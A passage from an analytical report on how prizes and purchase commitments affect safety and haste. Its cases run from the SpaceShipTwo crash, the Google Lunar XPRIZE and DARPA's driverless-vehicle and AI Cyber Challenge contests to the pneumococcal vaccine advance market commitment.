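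Both craft had a "feather", a tail section that pivots upwards to slow and steady the craft as it falls back into the atmosphere. Pilots were supposed to unlock SpaceShipTwo's feather at 1.4 times the speed of sound. Alsbury unlocked it at about 0.8, when the forces on the tail were strong enough to push it up without any further command, and the craft broke apart.

In 2015, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) mainly blamed Scaled for failing to consider and protect against the possibility that a single human error could destroy the craft. The company's hazard analysis had assumed that the pilots would operate the feather correctly, and nothing in the design stopped them from unlocking it early. The time pressure that the NTSB cited was the few seconds in which Alsbury had to complete his tasks, not a hurried test schedule. He was also dealing with vibration and acceleration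 that he had not experienced recently and that the simulator did not reproduce.

The investigators also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its rules required a hazard analysis that covered human error. FAA staff recognised that Scaled's analysis fell short, but the agency waived the requirement without the company asking it to. Managers had pressed the staff to decide on permits within a 120-day limit. This pressure on FAA staff is the best evidence that haste may have contributed to the crash.

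### Whether the prize had anything to do with the accidents

Neither Cal/OSHA nor the NTSB blamed the prize. Any connection has to rest on the substantial overlap between the two projects, which shared the company, some of the pilots, the type of motor and the feather.

XPRIZE credits the contest with launching a new industry, and points out that Branson licensed the winning technology to create Virgin Galactic. If the contest did have that effect, it also helped bring about the tests and flights in which people died. The rules may have mattered too. They required two successful flights by any pilot the team chose, so Scaled could satisfy them with a few highly skilled people. They did not require a design that could survive a pilot's mistake, which matters far more in a craft that will fly paying passengers every week.

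The case against a link between the prize and the accidents is stronger if the supposed link is carelessness. The accidents happened three and ten years after the foundation paid the prize. By then Scaled was working for a customer, under commercial pressures that did not come from the prize rules. SpaceShipTwo was also a new and larger vehicle, and its designers had years to add a safeguard to the feather. Rutan had been thinking about crewed spacecraft since at least 1995, a year before the foundation announced the contest, so he might have built something similar without it.

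The prize plausibly led to more rocket flights and therefore more exposure to danger. Nothing in the official findings suggests that the prize's rules made Scaled train its staff badly or leave human error out of its analysis.

### The Google Lunar XPRIZE

In September 2007 the foundation announced a harder contest, funded by Google. It offered $20 million to the first team to land a rover on the Moon, drive it 500 metres and send back high-definition pictures. A second prize of $5 million and bonuses of up to $5 million brought the total to $30 million. Teams had to raise at least 90% of their funding from private sources.

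The original rules offered the full first prize until the end of 2012 and $15 million until the end of 2014. The organisers then moved the final date to 2015, 2016, 2017 and finally 31 March 2018. The extension into 2017 depended on at least one team showing a launch contract by the end of 2015, so for a while the pressing deadline was for booking a launch. SpaceIL, an Israeli non-profit, produced a contract in October 2015.

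The foundation also added milestone prizes. In January 2015 it paid five teams a total of $5.25 million for proving their landing, driving or camera systems in tests on Earth. These prizes rewarded work that a hurried team is tempted to skip, and a team could win one without being the first to launch. The milestones announced in August 2017 instead offered $1.75 million for reaching the Moon and $3 million for a soft landing, which would have given a team with a finished lander but an unready rover a new reason to launch.

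In January 2018 the foundation accepted that no team could launch by the deadline at the end of March, and the prize money went unclaimed. The earlier extensions had spared teams from choosing between launching an unready craft and giving up. It is hard to know whether any would have launched an unready craft, because a Moon landing needs a rocket that costs tens of millions of dollars and most teams were still looking for money. Astrobotic, the American company that won the most in milestone prizes, left the contest in 2016 because it preferred a later launch to one that met the deadline. It could give up the prize because it expected other customers.

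Contestants who expect another deadline extension have less reason to finish on time, and a team that spends heavily to meet an early deadline may lose its advantage if the date is moved. No team was ready by any of the Google Lunar XPRIZE's earlier deadlines, so the extensions did not deprive anyone of a prize they were about to win.

### What became of the landers

Several teams kept working after the contest closed.

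| Former contestant | Launches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceIL | February 2019 | Crashed on the Moon in April 2019 |
| ispace, the Japanese company behind Team Hakuto | December 2022 and January 2025 | Crashed in April 2023 and June 2025 |
| Astrobotic | January 2024 | Leaked propellant soon after launch and never tried to land |

SpaceIL's lander, Beresheet, had few backup systems, partly to save money and weight. A motion sensor failed during the descent, and trying to restart it set off a chain of events that shut down the main engine. XPRIZE gave the team $1 million anyway.

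When the first ispace lander passed over a crater rim, its software rejected a correct altitude reading because it took the sudden change for a fault. The lander hovered far above the surface until it ran out of fuel. The company had changed the landing site late in the design process, and its simulations had not covered the new terrain well enough.

That was a gap in testing, and it occurred five years after the prize had expired. All these teams had at least 11 months more than the final deadline allowed, and their first landers still failed. Landing on the Moon cheaply was very difficult with or without a prize, and a launch in March 2018 would probably have failed too. No one was aboard, so the teams and their backers lost only equipment and money.

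### The dispute over Feed the Next Billion

Radar could show whether SpaceShipOne had reached 100 km. In a later contest, XPRIZE Feed the Next Billion, judges had to decide whether a substitute for chicken breast or fish fillet was close enough to the real thing. XPRIZE's *FAQ* listed a $15 million purse, with $7 million for first place, $2 million for second and $1 million for third. Six teams competed in the finals in Abu Dhabi in July 2024, and none won.

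XPRIZE (2024) announced on 11 October that the teams "came close" but none had won the grand prize. It had paid $3 million at the semi-final stage, and it said its judges had "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to declare a winner. Four of the six finalists replied in a joint statement, quoted in AgFunderNews' *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand*. They said the rules promised the money to the three highest scorers once all the pass-or-fail tests were met, and that nobody had told them of any further criteria.

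Kantha Shelke, a food scientist and one of the judges, told AgFunderNews that no team had reached the minimum score. A contestant replied that the public guidelines did not include one. The FAQ does not mention a minimum score, but it reserves first prize for a product that "meets or exceeds the requirements" and leaves second and third place to the judges' discretion.

The organisers had also changed the terms midway, adding a clause that gave the main sponsor, an arm of the Abu Dhabi government's research council, a 90-day right of first refusal over contestants' investment and licensing deals. Five companies, including Eat Just and Wild Type, left in early 2023 after the change. Contestants said that no business seeking venture capital could accept the clause. It would have obliged companies to show their deals to a possible investor before completing them, a heavy disclosure requirement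 for contestants who had already spent money on entering.

There is no sign that the finalists cut corners on safety. XPRIZE says they supplied extensive documentation and that their products went through rigorous safety tests. But the contest did distort their work. One finalist said that teams had diverted resources into products designed for the judges, for example by matching the protein content of meat at the expense of taste, and that the results were not ready to sell. Another said its team had decided how much to spend by estimating its chance of winning under the original rules. If there was a minimum score, publishing it at the start would have let teams estimate their chances properly or decide not to compete.

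## DARPA's driverless-vehicle and cybersecurity contests

The safety of the Ansari flights depended heavily on the teams' judgment. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, left much less to the contestants in its driverless-vehicle contests of 2004, 2005 and 2007. It inspected the vehicles in advance, kept people out of them and could stop any of them by radio. Vehicles hit fences and each other, but accounts of the three events mention no injuries. Some of the same engineers later joined a commercial race with few of these safeguards, and in 2018 a test car killed a pedestrian.

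### From one prize to three

Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. DARPA's first contest offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle completed a desert course fastest and within ten hours. The April 2003 version of DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* ruled out any other prize.

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert in 10 hours | 132 miles of desert in 10 hours | 60 miles of streets with traffic in 6 hours |
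| Prizes | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | 5, of which 4 met the time limit | 6 |
| Winner | None | Stanford's Stanley, 6 hours 53 minutes | Carnegie Mellon's Boss, 4 hours 10 minutes |

Carnegie Mellon's vehicle went furthest in 2004. According to DARPA's account, quoted in *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem* (Nagle, 2004), it left the course on a mountain bend after 7.4 miles and got stuck, and its front tyres caught fire. Officials disabled it by radio. In 2005, Stanford's vehicle, Stanley, beat the runner-up, again from Carnegie Mellon, by about 11 minutes (DARPA's report to Congress, 2006). Stanford received $2 million and the runner-up received nothing.

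DARPA narrowed this gap for the 2007 contest, the Urban Challenge. DARPA (2006) first announced prizes of $2 million, $500,000 and $250,000, plus up to $1 million each in development funding for selected teams. Other teams would earn $50,000 for reaching the qualifying round and $100,000 for passing it. The plan combined push funding, milestone prizes and a shared reward.

Congress then let DARPA's authority to award prizes lapse. According to PAVE's *Urban Challenge*, a page of posts by Princeton University's team, 11 teams received development grants, but the winners could expect only trophies. DARPA later restored the cash prizes, at the higher amounts in the table, but not the milestone payments.

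Unfunded teams could still apply after the news that there would be no prize money, and Princeton's did. Total applications fell by more than half from 2005, but city driving was also much harder, so the fall does not measure the effect of losing the money. Some teams had reasons to enter other than prize money. Austin Robot Technology's *DARPA Urban Challenge Technical Report* (2007) described training the next generation of researchers as almost as important as building a safe vehicle.

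### How DARPA controlled the danger

Nobody could ride in a competing vehicle, so competitors could not die in their machines as ocean fliers had in 1927. A runaway vehicle could still hit a bystander, so DARPA screened the entries in stages.

In 2005 DARPA staff watched a five-minute video from each of 136 teams, then visited 118 of them. At each visit, the team's vehicle made three runs over a course of about 200 metres, with turns and obstacles. Forty-three teams went on to an eight-day qualifying event at a California speedway. Every vehicle had to pass a safety check and an emergency-stop test before it could attempt the 2.5-mile test course. DARPA chose the best 23 for the desert race.

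The emergency stop had two settings. One paused the vehicle through its own computer so it could continue later. The other was for use if the computer failed to respond, and shut down the engine and any other necessary system. DARPA first planned to have teams build their own emergency stops but then decided to supply the radio equipment itself, which gave teams less opportunity to economise on it.

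On the day of the race, an escort vehicle carrying a remote stop followed each contestant. DARPA had closed the area to teams ten weeks earlier, and it revealed the exact route only two hours before each start. It also set speed limits for each stretch, which limited how much a team could gain by going faster. A vehicle driving at those limits would have needed about six hours to finish. Under the 2003 rules, the vehicles were to start together, but in 2005 DARPA started them five minutes apart and timed each one separately.

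The 2007 contest put driverless vehicles in traffic with human drivers. DARPA used a closed air force base, laid more than four miles of concrete barriers, and hired professional drivers for 30 cars fitted with safety cages and fire systems. In eight days of qualifying, driverless vehicles struck only one of these cars. According to Auburn University's *Auburn team semifinalists for DARPA Urban Challenge* (2007), the top 20 teams were to reach the final, but DARPA admitted 11, which suggests that it took only teams that met a standard.

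DARPA also removed vehicles during the final. Almost half the field was out by mid-morning, including a military truck that officials stopped moments before it drove into a building. According to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007), 150 officials judged the driving by California's driver handbook. Dangerous driving added time to a team's result. Stanford's Junior finished a minute before Boss, but DARPA compared run times and violations overnight and gave Boss first prize.

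These precautions were expensive. DARPA spent about $7.8 million running the 2005 contest, nearly four times the prize, and used more than 200 people in the last two weeks. The precautions also applied only at DARPA's own sites. Teams were responsible for the safety of their own tests, and the 2003 rules did not require them to carry liability insurance. DARPA's report to Congress does not include a count of accidents in those tests.

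### Hurry before the 2007 final

Fixed dates put teams under pressure even though DARPA controlled the course. Auburn's team stayed up all night before its last test for the site visit. Princeton's team converted its car in about three months and brought it to the qualifying event in poor condition, according to PAVE's *2007 Urban Challenge*.

A team led by Ford was unusually frank about its problems. *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications* (McBride, Ivan and colleagues, 2008) describes how the brakes on the team's truck could stop working after holding it still for too long. The truck would then roll forward at idling speed and ignore the pause command. This happened at the site visit, where DARPA suggested putting the truck into park during long pauses. The team had already thought of this but had not had time to do it.

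The team made the change, but the brakes failed again at the qualifying event. The truck crossed a street onto a lawn, and the same fault kept the pause command from working. Officials then sent the disable command, which was a useful precaution because it applied the parking brake through a circuit that did not depend on any computer.

On the morning of the final, the Ford team found bad data coming from a controller and fixed a loose connection. It decided not to restart the whole system, because only two vehicles were ahead of it and the navigation unit needed about 20 minutes to settle. When officials launched the truck, it steered hard left. They returned it to the start, and it set off normally after a full restart. McBride and colleagues call the decision not to restart earlier "a clear mistake". The team cut this corner because of its starting slot rather than out of fear that a particular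 rival would win. It was also cautious in switching off sensors and software whose faults it did not understand.

McBride and colleagues used the share of vehicles that finished to estimate that the finalists failed about once every 100 miles in both 2005 and 2007. Americans drove about 1.1 million miles for each injury. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a failure that ends a contest run need not hurt anyone, but a vehicle good enough to win a prize was clearly not ready for public roads.

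### The collision between the MIT and Cornell vehicles

About four and a half hours into the 2007 final, MIT's Talos and Cornell's Skynet collided at a junction. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008), written by members of both teams, reconstructs the accident from the two vehicles' logs.

Skynet reached the junction first. Its software had drawn the lane too narrowly beside a concrete barrier, and a sensor error then produced a false obstacle. Skynet stopped partway through its turn, reversed and stopped again. Talos should have waited behind Skynet's escort vehicle, but a software bug made the lane appear three metres wider than it was. Talos drove around the escort and began to pass Skynet.

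Neither vehicle's software predicted what the other would do. To avoid mistaking walls for traffic, MIT had programmed Talos to treat an object as moving only if it exceeded 3 metres per second. Skynet was moving at 1.5 metres per second, so Talos steered around it as if it were stationary and turned in front of it. Skynet's planning software ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane. Skynet's sensors began tracking Talos as a moving object only a second before the impact.

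Talos's software detected the danger about half a second before the collision, and DARPA remotely paused the vehicle 0.15 seconds later, too late to prevent contact. Talos was travelling at only about walking pace, and both vehicles had minor scrapes. Both finished the course after officials separated them. The low speed and the absence of people in the vehicles did more to limit the harm than the remote stop.

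Fletcher and colleagues attribute the lane bug to a gap in testing, but regard most of the other causes as difficult trade-offs. MIT had stopped trying to identify which objects were vehicles after an earlier version of its software lost track of one at the site visit and took that vehicle's turn at a junction. The new method worked well for most of the race but could not recognise a slow vehicle that was about to move. More testing might have exposed the lane bug, but Fletcher and colleagues do not suggest that either team skipped a planned test to get ahead.

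The remote stop could also create danger. In another incident, officials paused one vehicle so its escort could catch up, just as a second vehicle was moving into the same lane. They had to pause the second vehicle to prevent a crash. Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions and close calls, including an earlier collision between Talos and a German entry, Caroline. In its own account, DARPA calls the MIT–Cornell collision the "first true accident of the day" and does not mention the earlier one.

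### What the teams shared

DARPA required teams to submit technical papers from the start. For the 2004 contest, it promised to keep the papers confidential until after the race and then publish them, except for attachments that a team marked as proprietary. Team Overbot (2003) restricted its paper until the day of the race. DARPA also published SciAutonics' paper as a service to people seeking technical information. The delay protected each team's ideas while they could affect the result, then let others learn from them.

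In 2005 DARPA published the teams' papers to encourage teams and other researchers to exchange information. The papers did not reveal everything, and Stanford called its own a high-level overview for the public. The 2003 rules let teams keep all their patents, software rights and trade secrets, though in 2007 the government took limited licence rights to technology it had funded.

Teams also shared voluntarily, sometimes with direct rivals. Ford's team realised after its 2007 site visit that it could not finish its own software in time. In August it agreed to use MIT's, with DARPA's permission. The two teams tested their vehicles together for about a week, then stopped exchanging technical help to avoid an unfair advantage over the other teams, and both reached the final.

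Under simple racing models, a team would not help a rival in this way. But Ford and MIT already had a research alliance, and Ford had helped MIT obtain its vehicle. Continuing that relationship was probably worth more to them than a slightly better chance at the prize.

Some knowledge spread through sales. Team DAD, a 2005 contestant, built a rotating laser sensor with 64 beams. Velodyne, the company behind the team, sold a later version to other contestants, including MIT and Ford's team. Velodyne's owners could earn more by selling the sensor to rivals than by keeping it to themselves.

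After the 2007 final, MIT posted Talos's race logs online, along with the software for viewing them. The joint analysis is a rare case of two competitors publishing the faults in both their vehicles. It would have been harder to produce if either team had been protecting a product or defending itself in a lawsuit.

### Waymo, Uber and the death in Tempe

Google started a driverless-car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's 2005 team. It hired Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's 2007 team, and Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a riderless motorcycle in the desert contests. The project became a company, Waymo, in 2016.

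Levandowski left in January 2016 and started a driverless-truck company, Otto, which Uber agreed to buy that August. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files, including designs for laser sensors, before leaving. The evidence included a message in which he told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that they were in a race and that second place was the first loser.

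The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, so no court decided whether Uber had used the files. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential technology. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing one of the files and received a presidential pardon in 2021.

A month after the settlement, on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to reduce false alarms, and had disabled the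 Volvo's own automatic braking while Uber's system was driving.

The safety operator behind the wheel was looking at her phone, and the NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier. Arizona's weak oversight of testing was another contributing factor.

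DARPA's contests differed from Uber's testing most clearly in who could stop the vehicle. DARPA assigned a separate crew and a command centre to watch each vehicle, and it could refuse an entry that seemed unsafe. Uber decided for itself when its cars were ready and relied on one employee to notice a mistake. It also tested on a public road, and Herzberg had not agreed to take part in the test.

There is less evidence that racing caused these choices. The New York Times reported soon after the crash that Uber's staff were under pressure to launch a driverless service by the end of the year and to impress their new chief executive. That suggests haste, but the NTSB did not conclude that Uber cut its safeguards to catch Waymo. Using one operator instead of two would also have saved Uber money even if it had no rival.

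### Whether the contests started the commercial race

The contests gave the companies experienced engineers and public proof that driverless vehicles could work. Without the contests, the commercial race would probably have started later. But DARPA (2014) acknowledged that their effect on later development was not easy to quantify, and people such as Thrun might have worked on driverless cars anyway.

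The prizes could not have motivated the companies' later competition. DARPA had paid the last of them by the time Google began, and the companies were competing for a taxi and trucking market worth far more than $2 million. Uber also feared that a rival with driverless taxis could undercut its whole business. Not every finalist expected a race after the contests. Ford's team wrote in 2008 that driver assistance would improve gradually, and rejected forecasts of fully driverless production cars by 2015.

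Teams with similar technical training shared papers and even software under DARPA's rules, while companies that hired from those teams fought over files. This is better evidence than Levandowski's career, which spans both periods but is only one case. The technology was also much closer to market by the time of those disputes, so the change in rules cannot explain the whole difference. On balance, the contests helped to make the race possible, but there is little sign that their prize rules made engineers secretive or careless.

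### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025

DARPA held a contest for automated cyber defence, the Cyber Grand Challenge, in 2016. In August 2023 it announced the AI Cyber Challenge, in which contestants built AI systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. Some recent proposals for AI safety funding cite DARPA's contests as a model.

| Stage | Payment |
|---|---|
| Support for small businesses | $1 million to each of seven companies |
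| Semi-final, August 2024 | $2 million to each of seven teams |
| Final, August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million |

These payments total $29.5 million, of which only $8.5 million depended on rank in the final. A finalist that came last still had $2 million from the semi-final. The winner received $1 million more than the runner-up, the same cash gap as in 2007, although the total prize money was much larger.

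Organisers planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs, so the competing systems could work on realistic code without endangering the programs' users. Faster submissions earned more points, but inaccurate ones lowered a team's score, so teams had some reason to hurry but could not gain by submitting many guesses. Repairing a flaw earned more points than finding one.

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the final. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori came second and third. Together the seven finalists found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. In the semi-final, teams had found 22 and repaired 15. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied repairs for 11 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average.

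The finalists had to release their systems as open-source software, and they knew this before they competed. Harrison, by contrast, learned what he would have to disclose only after his watch had passed its trial. Because the release came after the final, teams could still keep their methods from rivals during the contest. Four teams had published their systems when DARPA announced the results, and the others were to follow. Releasing these systems carries a risk that publishing the driverless-vehicle papers did not, because attackers can also use a program that finds software flaws.

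Getting people to use the systems has been harder than publishing them. The teams built their systems for the contest's cloud computers, so outsiders could not simply download and run most of them. Trail of Bits released a laptop version of its system, and members of Team Atlanta built OSS-CRS, a common framework for running the finalists' tools elsewhere. DARPA and a partner health research agency added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that brought the technology into software used by critical infrastructure. In the first months after the contest, much of the reported use was by the teams and their partners.

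## Advance market commitments for vaccines and carbon removal

DARPA paid several finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge, but it still ranked them. Under an advance market commitment (AMC), every supplier that meets the standard can earn money, so there is no first place. The best-studied AMC subsidised pneumococcal vaccine for poorer countries between 2010 and 2020. Its terms gave manufacturers little reason to cut corners, but the first two vaccines it subsidised were almost finished when it began. The Covid-19 vaccines of 2020 were a harder test, because companies still had to run the trials and governments badly wanted them to hurry.

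### The terms of the pneumococcal AMC

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that it killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine existed, but almost all the demand came from rich countries.

Once a company has built a factory to supply poor countries, buyers can push the price down towards the cost of production, and the company never recovers its investment. A company that foresees this builds too small a factory or none at all. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) calls this a hold-up problem. Harrison faced something similar when Parliament added conditions to the longitude reward. An advance market commitment (AMC) sets the terms before anyone invests. Kremer, Levin and Snyder helped to design the pneumococcal AMC, so they are not neutral judges of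 it.

Six donors put up $1.5 billion for the pneumococcal advance market commitment (AMC). Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poorer countries, ran the scheme, and UNICEF bought the doses for 73 eligible countries. Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works* lists the donors as Italy ($635 million), the United Kingdom ($485 million), Canada ($200 million), Russia ($80 million), Norway ($50 million) and the Gates Foundation ($50 million).

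WHO wrote the quality standard. Its *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* required a vaccine to cover the strains behind at least 60% of serious infections in the target region, including types 1, 5 and 14. The only pneumococcal vaccine of this kind on sale in 2008 lacked types 1 and 5, so it would not have qualified. The standard also covered safety, dosing and packaging. An independent committee could later relax the standard but not tighten it, which protected companies from the kind of change that Harrison suffered.

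Each vaccine first had to pass WHO prequalification, a check of its quality, safety and efficacy. The Independent Assessment Committee then checked whether it met the requirements specific to the AMC. Gavi's *AMC Independent Assessment Committee (IAC) Meeting* (2008) records that one member left because a new job at the Gates Foundation, a donor, made him ineligible. The Board of Longitude had no such rule on conflicts of interest when Maskelyne judged Harrison's watch.

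A supplier signed a ten-year contract and received $7 a dose at first. Gavi and the recipient country paid the long-term price, which could not exceed $3.50, and the donors' fund paid the rest. Once its share of the fund ran out, the supplier had to keep selling at the long-term price until the contract ended.

Each supplier's share of the fund matched the share it promised to supply of the 200 million doses a year that Gavi expected to need, so promising twice as many doses earned twice the subsidy. A simple top-up of $3.50 a dose, with no link to capacity, would have worked badly if only one company qualified. A company making 30 million doses a year would have used up the $1.5 billion fund in about 14 years, and one making 60 million in about seven. Either would have collected the full amount, so a bigger factory would only have brought the money sooner.

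### What a manufacturer earned

The table compares the first contracts of GSK, a British company, and the Serum Institute of India, which joined ten years later. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* gives the terms of each contract, and the last five rows are derived from those terms.

| | GSK, 2010 | Serum Institute, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Doses promised | 30 million a year, 300 million in total | 10 million a year, 100 million in total |
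| Share of the fund | 15%, or $225 million | 5%, or $75 million |
| Long-term price | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| Top-up on early doses | $3.50 | $5.00 |
| Doses sold at $7 | 64.3 million | 15 million |
| Doses sold at the long-term price | 235.7 million | 85 million |
| Total revenue | $1,275 million | $275 million |
| Average revenue per dose | $4.25 | $2.75 |

GSK earned somewhat less than this because it cut its long-term price to $3.05 starting in 2017. The subsidy averaged 75 cents per promised dose in both contracts, so Serum's lower price did not earn it a larger subsidy. Serum did get the money sooner, because the fund paid it $5 for each early dose instead of $3.50.

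### Why a second supplier still gained

GSK and Pfizer signed their first contracts on the same day in March 2010, each for 30 million doses a year. GSK's vaccine passed the committee in April and Pfizer's in August, according to Gavi. Each company secured $225 million. In a winner-take-all contest, GSK's four-month lead could have won it the whole prize. Pfizer eventually received $698 million and GSK $540 million, because countries wanted more of Pfizer's vaccine.

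The fund was limited, however, and early suppliers could have claimed all of it. So UNICEF held back part of the expected demand in each round of contracts. The share of the fund remaining was 70% after the first round and 27% after the third, in 2013. A company still running trials could expect some of the money to be left.

Kremer and colleagues point out that when no vaccine exists yet, saving part of the reward for later entrants weakens the incentive to develop the first one. An earlier proposal by Kremer and Rachel Glennerster, aimed at diseases such as malaria, would have concentrated the money on one supplier and relied on a price cap to keep the vaccine affordable. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) concluded that the best design depends heavily on how near the product is to market. A sponsor that most needs a breakthrough may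 therefore have a reason to bring back the large gap in payoffs between the first supplier and later ones, which an AMC can avoid.

### Why an unsafe vaccine earned nothing

A vaccine that failed WHO's checks received neither the top-up nor the long-term price. Its maker would also have lost whatever it had spent on trials and factories.

A rough calculation shows how this weakens the incentive to rush. Suppose that another year of testing would make approval certain, and that the company discounts later income by 10% a year. Waiting a year reduces the contract's value by about 9%, so skipping the tests pays only if the risk of rejection without them is below about 9%. If a year's delay meant losing a winner-take-all prize to a rival, skipping the tests would pay unless rejection were certain.

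The contracts also gave manufacturers a reason to care about safety after approval. Manufacturers were paid over ten years, and UNICEF guaranteed only 20%, 15% and 10% of the doses in the first three years. A vaccine found to be harmful in its second year could have lost most of its sales. The Ansari XPRIZE, by contrast, paid its winner once, and the payment did not depend on what happened to the technology afterwards.

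Companies did not lose their contracts over production problems either. GSK had manufacturing trouble in April 2013 and supplied 14 million fewer doses that year. UNICEF revised the delivery schedule every year but kept each contract's total the same, so a manufacturer could deliver late without losing the sale and had less reason to ship a doubtful batch.

These arguments rest on the contract terms, and there is little direct evidence about how carefully the companies behaved. The consultancy Dalberg carried out the final independent evaluation, published in French as Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021). Dalberg interviewed 71 people and organised its work around research, supply, uptake and impact, but did not test whether the AMC made companies more or less careful.

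Manufacturers had to show WHO how well their vaccines worked, but the AMC let them keep their production costs secret. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF 2020) argued that the AMC's designers might have set a lower price ceiling if companies had released more data on production and expansion.

### Children vaccinated and deaths averted

By the end of 2020 the fund had paid $1.31 billion in subsidies to three manufacturers, and UNICEF had bought 1.16 billion doses. Sixty of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues estimated that more than 150 million children had been immunised and 700,000 lives saved. Dalberg later estimated that 752,000 lives had been saved.

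Those estimates are of what the vaccine achieved, but some countries would have bought it without the AMC, because Gavi had decided in 2006 to offer it. To estimate what the AMC added, Dalberg asked how many lives the vaccine would have saved if it had spread as slowly as two others that Gavi supported without an AMC.

| Speed of introduction | Estimated lives saved |
|---|---|
| Actual pneumococcal programme | 752,000 |
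| As slow as the Hib vaccine, against another cause of meningitis | 346,000 |
| As slow as the rotavirus vaccine, against a cause of severe diarrhoea | 288,000 |

On these figures, the faster spread saved more than 400,000 lives, but the AMC cannot be credited with all of them. Dalberg called the comparison very imperfect, because vaccines also differ in the disease they prevent, their supply and their place in national plans. Officials in the countries it studied knew little about the AMC. They said they had adopted the vaccine because the disease killed many children, Gavi encouraged them and doses were available. The AMC probably helped make those doses available.

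Kremer and colleagues made a similar comparison with rotavirus vaccine and concluded that, at that vaccine's slower pace, 67 million fewer children would have received pneumococcal vaccine. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of outside reviews of their paper, noted that the estimates still needed some obvious robustness checks. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the AMC, but argue that the vaccine cost only $83 per year of healthy life gained, so even a small chance that the AMC sped up its introduction would justify the money. This is a good argument for having run the AMC, but it does not show whether a cheaper one would have worked as well.

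### Whether it came too late to affect research

Both of the first vaccines were already in large-scale human trials when WHO set the standard in 2008. MSF (2020) describes them as "at the brink of market entry" when the AMC launched. All five manufacturers that Dalberg interviewed said the AMC had not noticeably sped up their research.

Defenders reply that the fund was meant mainly to enlarge supply. Annual supply rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to about 150 million by 2016, and GSK said the AMC gave it the confidence to invest $400 million in capacity. But GSK and Pfizer had both planned some expansion before the launch, and GSK's new factory also served other markets. The evidence is clearer for a smaller change, the development of four-dose vials, which are cheaper to make and ship. Both companies developed them, and one told Dalberg that it would not have done so without the AMC.

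Supply still fell short at first. Almost every country that planned to introduce the vaccine in 2012 or 2013 had to wait, partly because of shortages. A promise to buy reassures a company only if it trusts the buyer's demand forecasts, and UNICEF and Gavi later regularly forecast more demand than appeared. Manufacturers complained about the cost of holding unsold stock.

The timing also limits what the pneumococcal AMC can show about safety. The companies had already done most of the risky research for rich markets, where regulators and patients were watching. An AMC for a product that has not been invented would reward companies while they were still choosing which trials to run, and the pneumococcal case provides almost no evidence about how they would behave then.

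### Whether the price was too generous

MSF called $3.50 a high price for countries that would eventually have to pay it themselves, and noted that Pfizer and GSK had cut it by only about 15% in a decade. Kremer and colleagues replied that the designers did not know the lowest price companies would accept, and that offering too little was a worse mistake than offering too much.

Their calculation compares prices of $3.50 and $2 per dose. They estimate that a dose adds 0.063 years of healthy life. The lower price saves $1.50, which buys about 0.0009 years if other health programmes cost $1,638 per year gained. The lower price is therefore better only if the chance that companies refuse it is below 1.5%. This threshold depends heavily on what else the money could buy, and it rises to 25% if other programmes can add a year of healthy life for $150.

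The economists also concede that at least one company would probably have accepted a lower price. Both companies stayed when Pfizer's price fell to $2.90, although one probably had much higher costs. Still, lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more for the same kind of vaccine.

Dalberg found that the AMC did little to make suppliers compete on price, partly because the subsidy depended on volume. A supplier that undercut its rival received the same total top-up.

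### Why later entrants were slow

The designers expected a third manufacturer to bring prices down by about 2015, but Serum did not enter until 2020, at $2 a dose. Serum told Dalberg that it had faced technical difficulties with the vaccine, regulatory problems in India and trials lasting eight or nine years. It also had a separate Gates Foundation grant, so its entry cannot be credited to the AMC alone. Another company, SK Chemicals, gave up after losing a patent case to Pfizer. The money set aside for later suppliers could not help SK Chemicals because it could not legally sell its vaccine.

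Technical and regulatory delays explain Serum's long trials just as well as the idea that a reserved share removes the pressure to rush. Nothing suggests that Serum could have gone faster and chose not to.

*Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020) reports that donors withdrew the money left in the reserve two days after Serum signed. It went to Covid-19 vaccines and to Gavi's ordinary pneumococcal programme. A vaccine from another Indian company, Biological E, came too late for the subsidy, and WHO (2025) has since published its assessment of that vaccine.

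Serum's contract runs to the end of the decade. Stop Pneumonia's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026) reported that 67% of the world's one-year-olds had received three doses in 2024. Only nine low- and middle-income countries, including India and Kenya, were using the cheapest vaccine. Competition has lowered the price on offer more than the price most countries pay.

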